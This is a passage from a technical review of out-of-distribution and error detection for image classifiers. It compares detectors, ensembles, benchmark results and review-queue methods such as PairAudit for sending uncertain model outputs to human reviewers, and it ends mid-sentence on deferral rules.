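The nearest-neighbour score's large lead over Mahalanobis distance may be specific to that network. Across the 44 networks that Müller and Hein tested, the nearest-neighbour score detected an average of 51% of novel images, fewer than the Mahalanobis score detected even without the repair. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that no method performed best on every collection of images.

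Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, flag pictures whose features are too close to a reference point, rather than too far from one. Before training, the features of all pictures lie near this point. Training moves the features of familiar pictures away from it and moves those of dissimilar pictures much less. The detector estimates the point from random noise, so it doesn't need the training data.

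### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Ensembles detect novelty through differences between networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend training five networks of the same design on the same data. Each starts from different random weights and goes through the examples in a different order. The ensemble's answer is the average of the five sets of probabilities. Giving each network its own random sample of the data made the results worse, because each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

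The networks learn to give similar answers for pictures like those they trained on, but the training data constrains their answers to other pictures less. Suppose the five networks give a picture of a squirrel probabilities of 99%, 95%, 90%, 60% and 20% for "cat". The average is 73%, which would turn the border yellow in the cat-and-dog task. A person using only the first network would see a green border.

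Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, gets a similar effect from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random activations at each step. If the operator leaves it on after training and runs the same picture through the network many times, the outputs vary, and their average and spread can serve as an uncertainty estimate. This avoids training several networks but requires many passes per picture (Huang and colleagues used 32).

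Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout by training networks on handwritten digits and then testing them on a mix of digits and letters, where any answer for a letter is wrong. Monte Carlo dropout was highly confident about some of the letters, so its accuracy was low even among its most confident answers. The ensemble did much better. The researchers suggest trusting such a system only when its confidence is above a chosen level, and otherwise using another solution, such as a person.

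### Splitting the uncertainty

An ensemble also gives information about why its average is uncertain. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k, which is zero when one category has all the probability and 1 bit when two categories have 50% each. For an ensemble, the total splits exactly into two parts:

H(average) = mean of H(p_m) + mean of KL(p_m ‖ average)

Here p_m is the set of probabilities from member m. The first part is the members' average uncertainty. The second is their disagreement, where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a member's probabilities are from the average. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measure disagreement as the sum of these divergences.

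| Members' answers | Total | Average member uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give A and B 50% each | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Half give A 100%, half give B 100% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| All give the same wrong answer 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same average, so a detector that uses only the average can't distinguish them, but they may call for different responses. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) distinguishes uncertainty in the data, such as noise or overlapping categories, from uncertainty about whether the model has captured the true pattern. A reviewer may do no better than the ensemble if every member gives 50/50 because the picture is too blurred, but if the members are confident and contradict each other, the picture may be clear to a person.

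The case in the bottom row triggers no alarm because every measure is zero, and a threshold low enough to flag it would flag everything. This can easily happen because all the ensemble members learned from the same data and lack the same categories, so nothing in their training makes them disagree about squirrels. In the experiment with letters, the members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like the digit 1.

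### Ensembles under growing shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), an influential early comparison, examined how well several kinds of uncertainty estimate hold up under covariate shift. For images, the researchers applied 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. As the distortion grew, accuracy fell and calibration worsened for every method. Ensembles of ten networks had the highest accuracy and, at the stronger levels, the best calibration. Five networks were enough for most of the gain. Size alone doesn't explain the gain, since a single network with twice as many filters did no better than the normal one under medium or strong distortion.

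Temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence to match accuracy on familiar data, worked well under small shifts but did worse than other methods as the shift grew. Good calibration on familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence of good calibration after conditions change.

Other methods beat ensembles on some tasks. On handwritten digits, a method that learns a range of values for each weight did best, but most methods gave high confidence to pictures that were not digits. On predicting ad clicks, Monte Carlo dropout overtook ensembles on one measure of probability accuracy once the shift was severe.

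Valdenegro-Toro's 2026 reproduction supports the general decline, finding the same growing mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Huang and colleagues ran a similar test with distorted ImageNet pictures but measured how well each method detected the distortion. The AUROC rose with the strength of the distortion for all the methods, including a five-network ensemble. Heavy shift therefore makes a model's confidence less reliable but the inputs easier to flag. A mild shift that already causes errors may be harder for a review system to handle.

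The cost of training an ensemble is a bigger obstacle now than in 2019. Müller and Hein point out that the best networks often depend on pre-training with large datasets, some of them private, so most users can't change how the network was trained. Few could repeat that training five times to build an ensemble.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced outlier exposure in 2019. This method trains a classifier on both its usual pictures and outliers, which are pictures that belong to none of its categories. For outliers, the classifier is trained to give all categories equal probability. A classifier of cats, dogs and horses would learn to give each of them 33% for a picture of a chair. Softmax confidence can then be used to detect outliers, with no extra computation per picture.

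The method depends on which outliers the developer chooses. A classifier trained with chairs and cars as outliers may not have learned to lower its confidence on squirrels. Huang and colleagues had to pick a separate collection of outliers for each kind of task. They used Japanese characters for a network that sorted clothing and photographs of celebrities for one that sorted dog breeds. They found no reasonable collection for bacterial DNA, so they left the method out of that test. The method's performance varied widely across the other tests.

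This dependence can also inflate published results. If the training outliers share categories with the novel test pictures, the model has already trained on those categories, and the test becomes an ordinary classification task. Zhang and colleagues report that the first version of their benchmark had this flaw and that the new version keeps the categories separate. Operators, by contrast, lack the outliers that would help most, because nobody has thought of them.

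### Costs and blind spots compared

| Family | Cost | Access needed | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, energy | Almost none | Probabilities or logits | Novel inputs with strong features of a known category |
| Mahalanobis distance | One run over the training data, then a distance per category | Internal features, labelled training data | Weak features, unless divided by length; near novelty |
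| Nearest neighbours | A search per input | Internal features, stored training examples | Novel inputs whose features fall among the training examples |
| Deep ensemble | About five times the training and running cost | Full control of training | Errors that all members share |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Many passes per input | A network with dropout layers | Confident errors that persist across passes |
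| Outlier exposure | Extra training, almost nothing per input | Control of training, a set of outliers | Novel inputs unlike the chosen outliers |

Softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance miss different errors, so a detector can combine them. Pohland and Tomlin use the classifier's output to estimate the probability that the answer is right if the picture is familiar, and multiply it by the probability that the picture is familiar, estimated from the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose a squirrel scores 0.98 × 0.30 = 0.29 and a half-hidden cat scores 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. A review threshold of 0.6 sends both to a person, whereas softmax confidence alone would pass the squirrel and distance alone would pass the cat. Pohland and Tomlin also tested ways of marking which part of the picture lowered the score, which could show a reviewer where to look. The product still fails when both estimates are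 wrong, as when a squirrel's features coincide with a cat's.

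## How well do detectors work when novel inputs resemble the training data?

Detectors miss novel inputs much more often when they resemble the training data than when they don't. Networks pretrained on very large image collections have narrowed the difference on standard tests, but some of these networks had already learned the supposedly novel categories. On a new set of especially confusable photographs, the best detector still misses about half of the novel ones at a 5% false-alarm rate.

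### The OpenOOD v1.5 results

OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, runs about 40 methods on the same tests. Its largest test uses ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-category version of ImageNet. The familiar inputs are 45,000 photographs that were not used to train the networks.

The near-novel inputs come from two collections. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. NINCO has 5,879 images, selected by hand to exclude familiar objects (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023, *In or Out?*). The far-novel inputs are plants from iNaturalist, surface patterns from Textures, and varied photographs from OpenImage-O. The researchers sorted these collections partly by how difficult they were for detectors, so some gap in performance between near and far is expected. The size of the gap and whether it shrinks are more informative than its existence.

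The table gives the AUROC for several detectors on ResNet-50, a common network trained only on ImageNet-1K. The last column comes from a smaller test with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories.

| Detector | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 76.0% | 85.2% | 88.0% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% | 87.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4% | 74.3% | 84.2% |
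| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 77.0% | 86.4% | 89.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1% | 90.2% | 90.6% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% | 75.3% |

ASH, which removes weak activations before computing the energy, was the best of the methods that work on an ordinary network without retraining. It rated a far-novel image as less novel than a familiar one in 4% of pairs, but this error rose to 22% for near-novel images. Energy clearly beat softmax confidence on far novelty but had no advantage on near novelty. Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing on near novelty.

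The ranking of the methods also changes from one column to the next. ASH is the best in the table on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, while nearest neighbours is the best on CIFAR-10 and the second worst on ImageNet's near novelty. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (Novello, Prudent and colleagues, 2024) observes that the best practice is therefore to try every method on the data at hand. This requires examples of novel inputs, which an operator may not have. One of the paper's alternatives is a majority vote, which flags an input if at least half of a group of detectors flag it. The operator can set each detector's threshold using only familiar inputs, but still has to choose which detectors to include.

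Detection depended on how the network was trained as well as on the scoring method. AugMix, a technique that trains the network on altered copies of its images, raised ASH's AUROC on near-novel inputs from 78% to 82%, the highest that Zhang and colleagues obtained for such inputs on ImageNet.

### Familiar objects that look different

In the standard test, every familiar photograph resembles the training data in style and quality. Zhang and colleagues also ran a "full-spectrum" test, in which images of known categories still count as familiar under covariate shift. They added 10,000 images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, a collection of objects in different artistic styles, and newly collected photographs. A good detector should accept all of these as familiar and still flag the novel categories.

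The detectors' AUROC for near novelty typically fell by more than ten points. It fell from 76% to 61% for softmax confidence. MOS, a method that trains the network on groups of related categories, had the smallest drop, from 73% to 66%.

Zhang and colleagues consider this a serious weakness, but the test is too strict for human review. ResNet-50 classified only 54% of the enlarged familiar set correctly, compared with 76% of the ordinary photographs. Many of the flags counted as false alarms would therefore alert a reviewer to a wrong answer.

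### Has the gap narrowed?

New scoring formulas have brought modest gains. *GAFD-CC* (2025) reports AUROCs of 75% on SSB-hard and 86% on NINCO, ahead of the seven other methods in its comparison. Its average across the two, 80%, is in the same range as the best results from 2023.

Better networks have made a larger difference. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) paired eight networks with 21 detectors. The table shows the share of novel images that the best detector for each collection caught at a 5% false-alarm rate. EVA02-L and DINOv3-7B are large networks that learned from huge image datasets before their final training on ImageNet-1K.

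| Collection | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (far) | 68.6% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 55.1% | 94.2% | 91.4% |
| Textures (far) | 66.3% | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| NINCO (near) | 40.6% | 83.1% | 81.9% |
| SSB-hard (near) | 26.9% | 66.9% | 48.6% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1K (near) | 19.8% | 35.0% | 35.6% |

On the five OpenOOD collections, ResNet-50 has an average detection rate of 63% for far novelty and 34% for near novelty, a gap of about 30 points. EVA02-L reaches 91% and 75%, which narrows the gap to 16 points. With DINOv3-7B, the gap is 24 points. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best detector for each kind of novelty, while an operator has to choose one detector in advance.

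Errors in the test collections can make detectors look worse than they are. Some of the "novel" images contain an object from a familiar category, and a detector that accepts them as familiar is scored as wrong. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such images from samples of 11 collections. When Rozumnyi and colleagues tested EVA02-L on these cleaned samples, the average share of novel images it missed fell from 22.6% to 12.2%.

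The last row of the table is for a new and much harder test. Rozumnyi and colleagues started with 2,597 ImageNet photographs that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any of the 1,000 categories. Two annotators examined each one using an AI-generated description, a reverse image search and pictures of similar categories, and a third helped settle disagreements. They confirmed 655 as novel, including one of a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray".

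These images were collected the same way as the familiar ones, so a detector can't rely on differences in style or source. More than half show something closely related to their original label, such as a different breed of dog. They are also harder to detect than near-novel images in general, because the people who built ImageNet had mistaken every one of them for a familiar category.

No combination of the eight networks and 21 detectors caught more than 36% of them. A different kind of model did better. Vision-language models such as SigLIP2 measure how closely a picture matches a written name. A detector can give such a model two lists, one with the familiar categories and one with other things the picture might show, and compute

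S(x) = (total match with the other names) / (total match with all names)

Each match is exp(s / 0.01), where s is the similarity between the picture and the name, so a small difference in similarity makes a large difference in the match. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.30 to "electric ray", 0.33 to "Denison barb", and much less to every other name. The match with "Denison barb" is then exp(3), or about 20, times as strong as the match with "electric ray", and the novelty score is 95%. If "Denison barb" were not on the second list, the score would be close to zero.

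SigLIP2's detection rate depended heavily on the category names it was given. Using only the familiar names and standard scores, it caught 28% of the novel photographs. With about 19,600 additional names, which GPT-5.4 produced when asked for close relatives of each category, it caught 49%. With the correct names of the 522 novel categories, it caught 94%. A team that can list the likely lookalikes for its task may be able to build a better detector this way, but the list won't help with things that nobody has thought of.

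### Were the novel categories really new to the networks?

EVA02-L learned the categories of ImageNet-21K before its final training on ImageNet-1K. The 980 categories in SSB-hard come from ImageNet-21K, so the network had already trained on them, even though they are not among its final output categories. It may have kept features that separate them from the ImageNet-1K categories.

Several results suggest that pretraining on ImageNet-21K has a large effect on detection. In tests by Müller and Hein, the network ConvNeXtV2-L detected 57% of NINCO images without this pretraining and 82% with it, although its accuracy on familiar images rose only from 86.1% to 88.2%. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks using novel images from ImageNet-21K. The networks pretrained on that collection had a much higher AUROC than others with nearly the same accuracy.

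Bitterwolf and colleagues split NINCO's categories by whether ImageNet-21K contains them, and most detectors did better on the categories it contains. They advise caution because the two groups have 9 and 55 categories and differ in difficulty. In both groups, the best detectors used networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. This suggests that broad pretraining also gives a network features that help detect categories it has never learned.

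DINOv3-7B is a useful comparison because it was trained on unlabelled images, without the ImageNet-21K category names. It nearly matches EVA02-L on NINCO but is 18 points behind on SSB-hard, despite having about 20 times as many parameters. One would expect this pattern if EVA02-L benefits from training on SSB-hard's categories. The comparison isn't conclusive, since the networks differ in other ways and DINOv3-7B's unlabelled images may have included some of the same categories.

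Vision-language models are trained on images and captions from the web, so everyday objects are rarely new to them. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey of detectors built on these models, recommends testing the detectors on more specialised material, such as pathology slides and satellite images.

The recent progress therefore applies mainly to things that are common in large image collections but missing from a particular model's set of labels. This is useful because many of the novel inputs a deployed model encounters will be of this kind. The progress is weaker evidence that detectors will catch objects that were also absent from the pretraining data, such as a new product or a newly discovered disease.

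### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues object that detectors measure distance or uncertainty rather than novelty, and argue that better formulas and larger networks can't fully solve the problem. Learning to tell cats from trucks doesn't require a network to learn what separates cats from dogs.

One reason feature-based scores, such as Mahalanobis distance, can fail is that novel and familiar inputs may have the same features. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 54%. Another distance measure would not have helped much, because the network had not learned features that distinguish dogs from cats.

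To see how common this is in larger networks, they trained a linear classifier on the features of familiar and novel images. Because an ordinary detector isn't trained on the novel images, they treat this classifier's performance as an upper bound for any feature-based method. Even with features from a very large network, DINOv2 ViT-G, the classifier's AUROC was more than five points below perfect on novel images that resembled the training data. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might separate more of the images.

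The other failure is the one behind relative Mahalanobis distance: irrelevant features drown out a useful difference. The effect grows with the number of features. Suppose familiar inputs vary independently in d features, each with a variance of 1. Their squared Mahalanobis distance then has an average of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). Now take novel inputs that differ in just one feature, by four standard deviations, which adds 16 to their average squared distance:

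| Number of features | Standard deviation of the familiar scores | Increase for novel inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 16, or 4 standard deviations |
| 512 | 32 | 16, or 0.5 standard deviations |

The detector clearly distinguishes the novel inputs with eight features, but its AUROC is only about 64% with 512, even though the one useful feature is equally informative in both cases.

Li and colleagues measured the size of this effect by using the novel images to find the most useful combinations of features. Keeping only those combinations raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But the best combinations for one collection of novel images made detection worse on others, so an operator can't choose them without knowing what kind of novel inputs to expect.

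Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, trained a linear detector on the features of familiar and novel images and found that it worked less well on novel images from collections it had not trained on. Across 11 ImageNet networks, its average AUROC was 98.9% when the novel test images came from a collection it had trained on and 91.7% when they came from one it had never seen. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the average dropped from 94.5% to 74.7%, which is below the 80.8% from a simple formula that used no novel images.

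The detector had mostly learned to recognise particular collections rather than novelty in general. Its near-perfect result on collections it had seen also suggests that the features of strong ImageNet networks usually contain the necessary information. For these networks, the main difficulty is knowing which features to use. Lee and Kang found no such inflation when a researcher used a separate validation collection to choose just one setting, which Zhang and colleagues' benchmark allows.

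Logit-based scores, such as softmax confidence and energy, have the same problem with overlapping features. They also fail when the model is confident about a novel input or when a familiar input is ambiguous. Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. It labelled the dogs "truck" with practically the same confidence as it had for real trucks.

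Collecting more training data doesn't solve the problem of detecting novel inputs that resemble it, and it makes some methods worse. Ensembles flag an input as novel when their models make different predictions about it. With more training data, fewer models fit the data, so the predictions differ less, even on novel inputs. In an experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, Li and colleagues found that an ensemble detector got worse with more training data, until it did about as poorly as a single model.

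An obvious alternative is to model the distribution of familiar inputs directly and flag whatever is improbable. Yet the chance that an input is novel depends on a ratio:

p(x | novel) / p(x | familiar)

Even a perfect model of familiar inputs can misjudge novelty, because it doesn't measure how likely an input is among novel ones. Li and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. Familiar and novel inputs follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2 respectively, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives −2 and 2 the same novelty score because they are equally far from 0. But if familiar and novel inputs are equally common, 2 is about seven times as likely to be novel as familiar, while −2 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar as novel. The model's novelty score has an AUROC of 86%. Treating higher numbers as more novel gives 92%,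 but requires knowing that the novel inputs lie on that side.

Li and colleagues also tested adding an "anything else" category to the classifier. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It put bottles and cans in the extra category, as intended, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Like outlier exposure, the method works only when the extra category's examples resemble the novel inputs. It could help a review team that keeps seeing the same kinds of novel case, but is less useful for a self-driving car, which may meet something different each time.

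### How much does this matter for an alarm?

The argument shows that no detector built from familiar data alone can catch every kind of novelty. But an alarm only has to direct people's attention better than random checks, which would catch 5% of novel inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate.

Most of the image detectors easily outperform random checks. EVA02-L detected 83% of novel images on NINCO, 17 times the random rate, and 35% on Fi-ImageNet-1K, seven times the random rate. Even one of the weaker combinations that Li and colleagues tested, softmax confidence from a small network on near-novel images, caught 17%, about three times the random rate.

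Some detectors miss most novel inputs that resemble the training data. Li and colleagues examined BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was 96% accurate on familiar text. When the sentences came from image captions, four logit-based detectors flagged only 4% to 5% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate, so random checks would have worked about as well. The task was the same, however, and BART may have answered many of those cases correctly.

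The misses are also spread unevenly, which is a more serious problem for human review. If a network trained on cats has no features that separate them from dogs, its detector will miss nearly all the dogs, however well it does on other animals. An average detection rate of 80% could mean that the detector catches four out of five inputs of every kind, or that it catches every input of four kinds and none of a fifth. In the second case, reviewers who see only flagged cases would never learn that the fifth kind exists, though occasional random checks of unflagged cases could reveal it.

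Medicine has many potential cases of near novelty. For example, a dermatology classifier may be given photographs of a skin condition that was absent from its training data, taken with the same cameras and in the same clinics as the training photographs. Among 100 patients with such a condition, a detector that worked as well as EVA02-L did on NINCO would flag 83, but one that worked only as well as EVA02-L did on Fi-ImageNet-1K would flag 35. The other 65 would get a wrong diagnosis without any warning.

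Those rates come from photographs of everyday things, so they show only how wide the range might be. A clinic could estimate its own rate by leaving a few known conditions out of the training data and checking how often the detector flags them. The most realistic test would leave out conditions that doctors often confuse with those still in the training data.

The reviewer may also find a flagged case difficult. Rozumnyi and colleagues' annotators knew ImageNet's categories well and had several kinds of evidence for each photograph, but could not settle on a label for 980 of the 2,597. Earlier annotators had marked 474 of the photographs as belonging to no ImageNet category, but 197 of those did contain an object from one. When novel inputs resemble the training data, a reviewer may need specialist knowledge and the option of leaving a case undecided.

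## Does a novelty score pick out the cases a person should review?

A novelty score picks out some of the cases a person should review, but it also flags correct answers and misses errors on familiar inputs. It directly measures only whether an input is novel, not whether the model's answer is wrong or whether a person would do better. In tests that count errors instead of novel inputs, plain softmax confidence usually does about as well as purpose-built detectors, or better. The main weakness of softmax confidence is that it misses errors the model makes with high confidence, and novel inputs are a major source of those errors.

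### Novel inputs and wrong answers

An input can be familiar or novel, and the model's output can be right or wrong, which gives four kinds of case. A classifier of cats and dogs may label an ordinary photograph of a dog "dog" (familiar and right) or label a half-hidden dog "cat" (familiar and wrong). It may recognise a dog in a pencil drawing after training only on photographs (novel and right), or label a squirrel "cat" (novel and wrong). An alarm based only on novelty sends the squirrel and the correctly labelled drawing to a person but misses the mislabelled dog.

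Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give real accuracies that can fill in the four cells. One of their networks was right about 93.7% of ordinary small photographs and 80.4% of the same photographs brightened by a factor of two. For 1,000 pictures of each kind, that makes:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (familiar) | 937 | 63 |
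| Brightened (novel) | 804 | 196 |

A perfect detector of brightened pictures would flag all 1,000 pictures in the bottom row. Reviewers would find 196 errors among them but never see the other 63 errors, about a quarter of the total. It is also much easier to settle whether an answer is wrong than whether a brightened picture counts as novel. The second question is a matter of taste, which is one of Guérin and colleagues' objections to scoring detectors on novelty.

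When novel inputs belong to new categories, the model can't classify any of them correctly, so every flag on a novel input marks an error. But the model also makes errors on familiar inputs, and a perfect novelty detector would miss those. Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector by using the true labels of their test images. In at least half of the 18 tests with new categories, it missed more than 7% of the model's errors. It missed a larger share under covariate shift and in tests with images altered slightly to fool the model.

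The size of that gap depends heavily on how common novel inputs are. With 1,000 ordinary pictures and 1,000 from new categories, a perfect detector would catch 1,000 of the network's 1,063 errors, or 94%. With 1,000 ordinary pictures and only 20 from new categories, it would catch 20 of 83, or 24%. A test collection that is half novel therefore makes a novelty alarm look much more useful than it would be where novel inputs are rare.

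### Scoring detectors on errors

Several groups have retested detectors on how well they catch the model's errors. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out that the usual novelty test rewards a detector for accepting a familiar image even when the model has misclassified it. They propose using the area under the risk-coverage curve instead. To compute it, a tester removes cases step by step, starting with those with the lowest confidence, and averages the error rate among the remaining answers over all the steps.

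Suppose a model gives four answers, two right and two wrong. If it is most confident in the two right answers, the error rates for its top one, two, three and four answers are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2, which average 21%. If the answers ranked by confidence are right, wrong, right, wrong, the rates are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, which average 33%. A lower average is better. Greater model accuracy also lowers the average, which fits the aim of having fewer unnoticed errors of any kind.

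Jaeger and colleagues compared softmax confidence with methods from four research fields whose methods had seldom been tested against one another. The table shows their results for softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance, both using vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet.

| Test | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Camera-trap pictures, familiar | 8.6% | 18.8% |
| Camera-trap pictures, known species under shift | 7.1% | 17.0% |
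| Camera-trap pictures, new species | 26.7% | 36.0% |
| Small photographs, corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Small photographs, similar new categories | 23.8% | 21.9% |

Softmax confidence did better than Mahalanobis distance on every test with familiar images or covariate shift, and Mahalanobis distance did better only on some tests with new categories. No method in the study beat the softmax baselines across all conditions.

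Rounding top probabilities to exactly 1 could have hidden this result. On one dataset of small photographs, storing the logits at 64-bit instead of 32-bit precision raised the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 86% to 95%.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, similarly found that no detector consistently beat softmax confidence by a significant margin. They tested nine detectors with 45 classifiers, giving equal weight to rejecting an answer that matches the human label and accepting one that doesn't.

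Their comparison of softmax confidence with a detector called GradNorm depends heavily on which familiar images count as cases to accept. On new categories, GradNorm's rate of missed novel images was about 28 points lower than softmax confidence's when all the familiar images counted. When only the correctly classified ones counted, softmax confidence was about 17 points ahead. Much of softmax confidence's apparent weakness came from flagging familiar images that the model had misclassified, which a reviewer would want flagged.

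Which detector did better also depended on the threshold. On an older network, VGG19, Zhu and colleagues set each detector to accept 99% of correctly classified training images. Softmax confidence then misjudged 31.8% of test images, and ReAct, the energy method that caps high activations, misjudged 33.7%. When they set the detectors to accept 95%, ReAct did slightly better, misjudging 21.2% of test images compared with 21.8% for softmax confidence.

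When two categories tie, softmax confidence flags the picture, but the energy score does not if both logits are high. Such ties are a common cause of error on familiar inputs, which helps explain these results.

Guérin and colleagues also found that ranking detectors by how well they detect novelty didn't give the same order as ranking them by how well they catch errors. They suggest improving detectors that learn what normal inputs look like by leaving out the training images that the model misclassifies. For one detector, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with practically no loss of precision.

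These experiments are several years old and their networks are weak by current standards, so the exact margins may not carry over, but the distinction between novelty and error is still in use. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which covers camera-assisted aircraft landing, also considers novelty at best a rough proxy for error, and treats inputs outside the model's reliable range as a separate target for monitoring.

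### Errors made with high confidence

Softmax confidence can't distinguish an error from a right answer with the same confidence, even if the model is well calibrated. If a model gives 100 answers at 95% confidence and 95 are right, it is perfectly calibrated on those answers, but any confidence threshold will send either all 100 to a reviewer or none.

Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025) object to average calibration scores for this reason in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*. Their method uses similar past cases to sort predictions into probably right and probably wrong, then lowers the confidence of the second group so that a threshold can catch them. They report fewer confident errors than with standard calibration methods on two collections of small photographs.

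Unfamiliar examples of known categories are a particular problem. Li and Hoiem (2020), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, trained a classifier to label people's gender from photographs, then tested it on an age group missing from the training data. Among answers with 99% confidence, errors were 12 times as common for the unfamiliar age group as for the familiar one. Several methods reduced such errors, and an ensemble of calibrated networks worked best overall.

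Another approach is to look inside the model for the evidence behind an answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether an image activates the internal features that the model's final step relies on, and discarding the answer if it doesn't, even if the image looks normal and the output is confident. This check could catch errors that tests of the image and the output would both miss, but it depends on having identified the right features.

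### PairAudit: looking outside the review queue

Tao and Jiang's PairAudit, published in October 2026, looks for confident errors by comparing a prediction with those around it. It works on network traffic, where an intrusion detector labels each item "attack" or "benign" and the items form a graph of connections. The usual review queue starts with the least confident predictions and stops when the review budget runs out. PairAudit searches the predictions left out of that queue for cases that might belong in it.

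For each item, it records the detector's probabilities and the average probabilities of the item's neighbours. An item labelled benign with 98% confidence looks odd if most of its neighbours look like attacks. But a legitimate shared server may connect to many infected devices, so that pattern is normal for a server. PairAudit therefore learns which patterns are common for each label, given the item's other features, and computes

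surprise = −log(density of this pattern for the predicted label, given the item's features)

The density comes from labelled examples of known traffic, so the method needs no examples of new attacks. In the main experiments, Tao and Jiang put surprising items with a benign label first, because missed attacks were the greater concern.

A surprising item is not necessarily an error, so PairAudit tests its suggestions before acting on most of them. Suppose the budget is 1,000 reviews:

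1. PairAudit picks 333 items from outside the queue and pairs them with 333 that it considers the least useful in the queue.
2. Reviewers check both members of 25 randomly chosen pairs, using 50 reviews.
3. For each pair, PairAudit notes whether only the outside item was an error, only the queued item was, or neither side had an advantage.
4. From these results, it estimates the probability that swapping the remaining 308 pairs would correct more errors. At 95% or more, with at least three pairs showing a difference, it makes the swap. Below 5%, it keeps the original items. In between, it checks more pairs.
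5. After a decision at this point, reviewers check 308 items from the chosen side and spend the last 642 reviews on the rest of the original queue.

The test checks both members of 25 pairs, which uses 25 more reviews than checking one member of each, so 25 items at the end of the queue go unreviewed. Tao and Jiang include this loss in their results.

They held one type of attack out of the training data in each of four main tasks and allowed review of 10% of the items. The table shows the average number of errors corrected. Trust Score compares an item's distance from examples of the predicted label with its distance from examples of other labels.

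| Unseen attack | Reviews | Softmax confidence | Energy | Trust Score | PairAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers | 2,531 | 225 | 188 | 201 | 328 |
| DoS Hulk | 2,712 | 1,098 | 827 | 1,984 | 1,887 |
| Ransom denial of service | 1,419 | 440 | 428 | 399 | 781 |
| Cross-site scripting | 1,141 | 383 | 410 | 550 | 463 |

PairAudit corrected 21% to 77% more errors than the softmax queue with the same number of reviews. Energy, the standard novelty score in the table, corrected fewer errors than softmax confidence in three of the four tasks, although all four contained a new kind of attack. Trust Score beat PairAudit in two tasks and did worse than the softmax queue in the other two.

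These gains came entirely from unseen attacks. In the ransom task, PairAudit corrected 461 more errors on the unseen attack and 121 fewer on known traffic, for a net gain of 340. In a separate test where only 1% of items were of an unseen type, it corrected 59 more errors than the softmax queue, and about two-thirds of those were on known traffic. So it can be worth looking for confident errors even when novel inputs are rare.

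The preliminary check also prevented a bad swap. On a network of physics researchers, which Tao and Jiang used as a control, the softmax queue corrected 1,120 errors. Making the proposed swap without checking would have reduced this to 863. PairAudit rejected the swap after 66 reviews and corrected 1,097 errors, 23 fewer than the softmax queue alone but 234 more than the unchecked swap.

Removing the neighbour information made PairAudit worse than the softmax queue on cross-site scripting but improved its result on ransom attacks. Tao and Jiang selected the tasks retrospectively. Their simulated reviewers never make mistakes, so real reviewers would probably correct fewer errors.

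### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Even a perfect error detector would send some cases to people who can't improve on the model. A deferral rule also has to account for the reviewer's mistakes and time.

C. K. Chow studied the trade-off between errors and rejected cases in 1970. In the form that Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe, every deferral has the same cost c, measured in units of one wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, keeping its answer has an expected loss of 1 − p. It should therefore defer when

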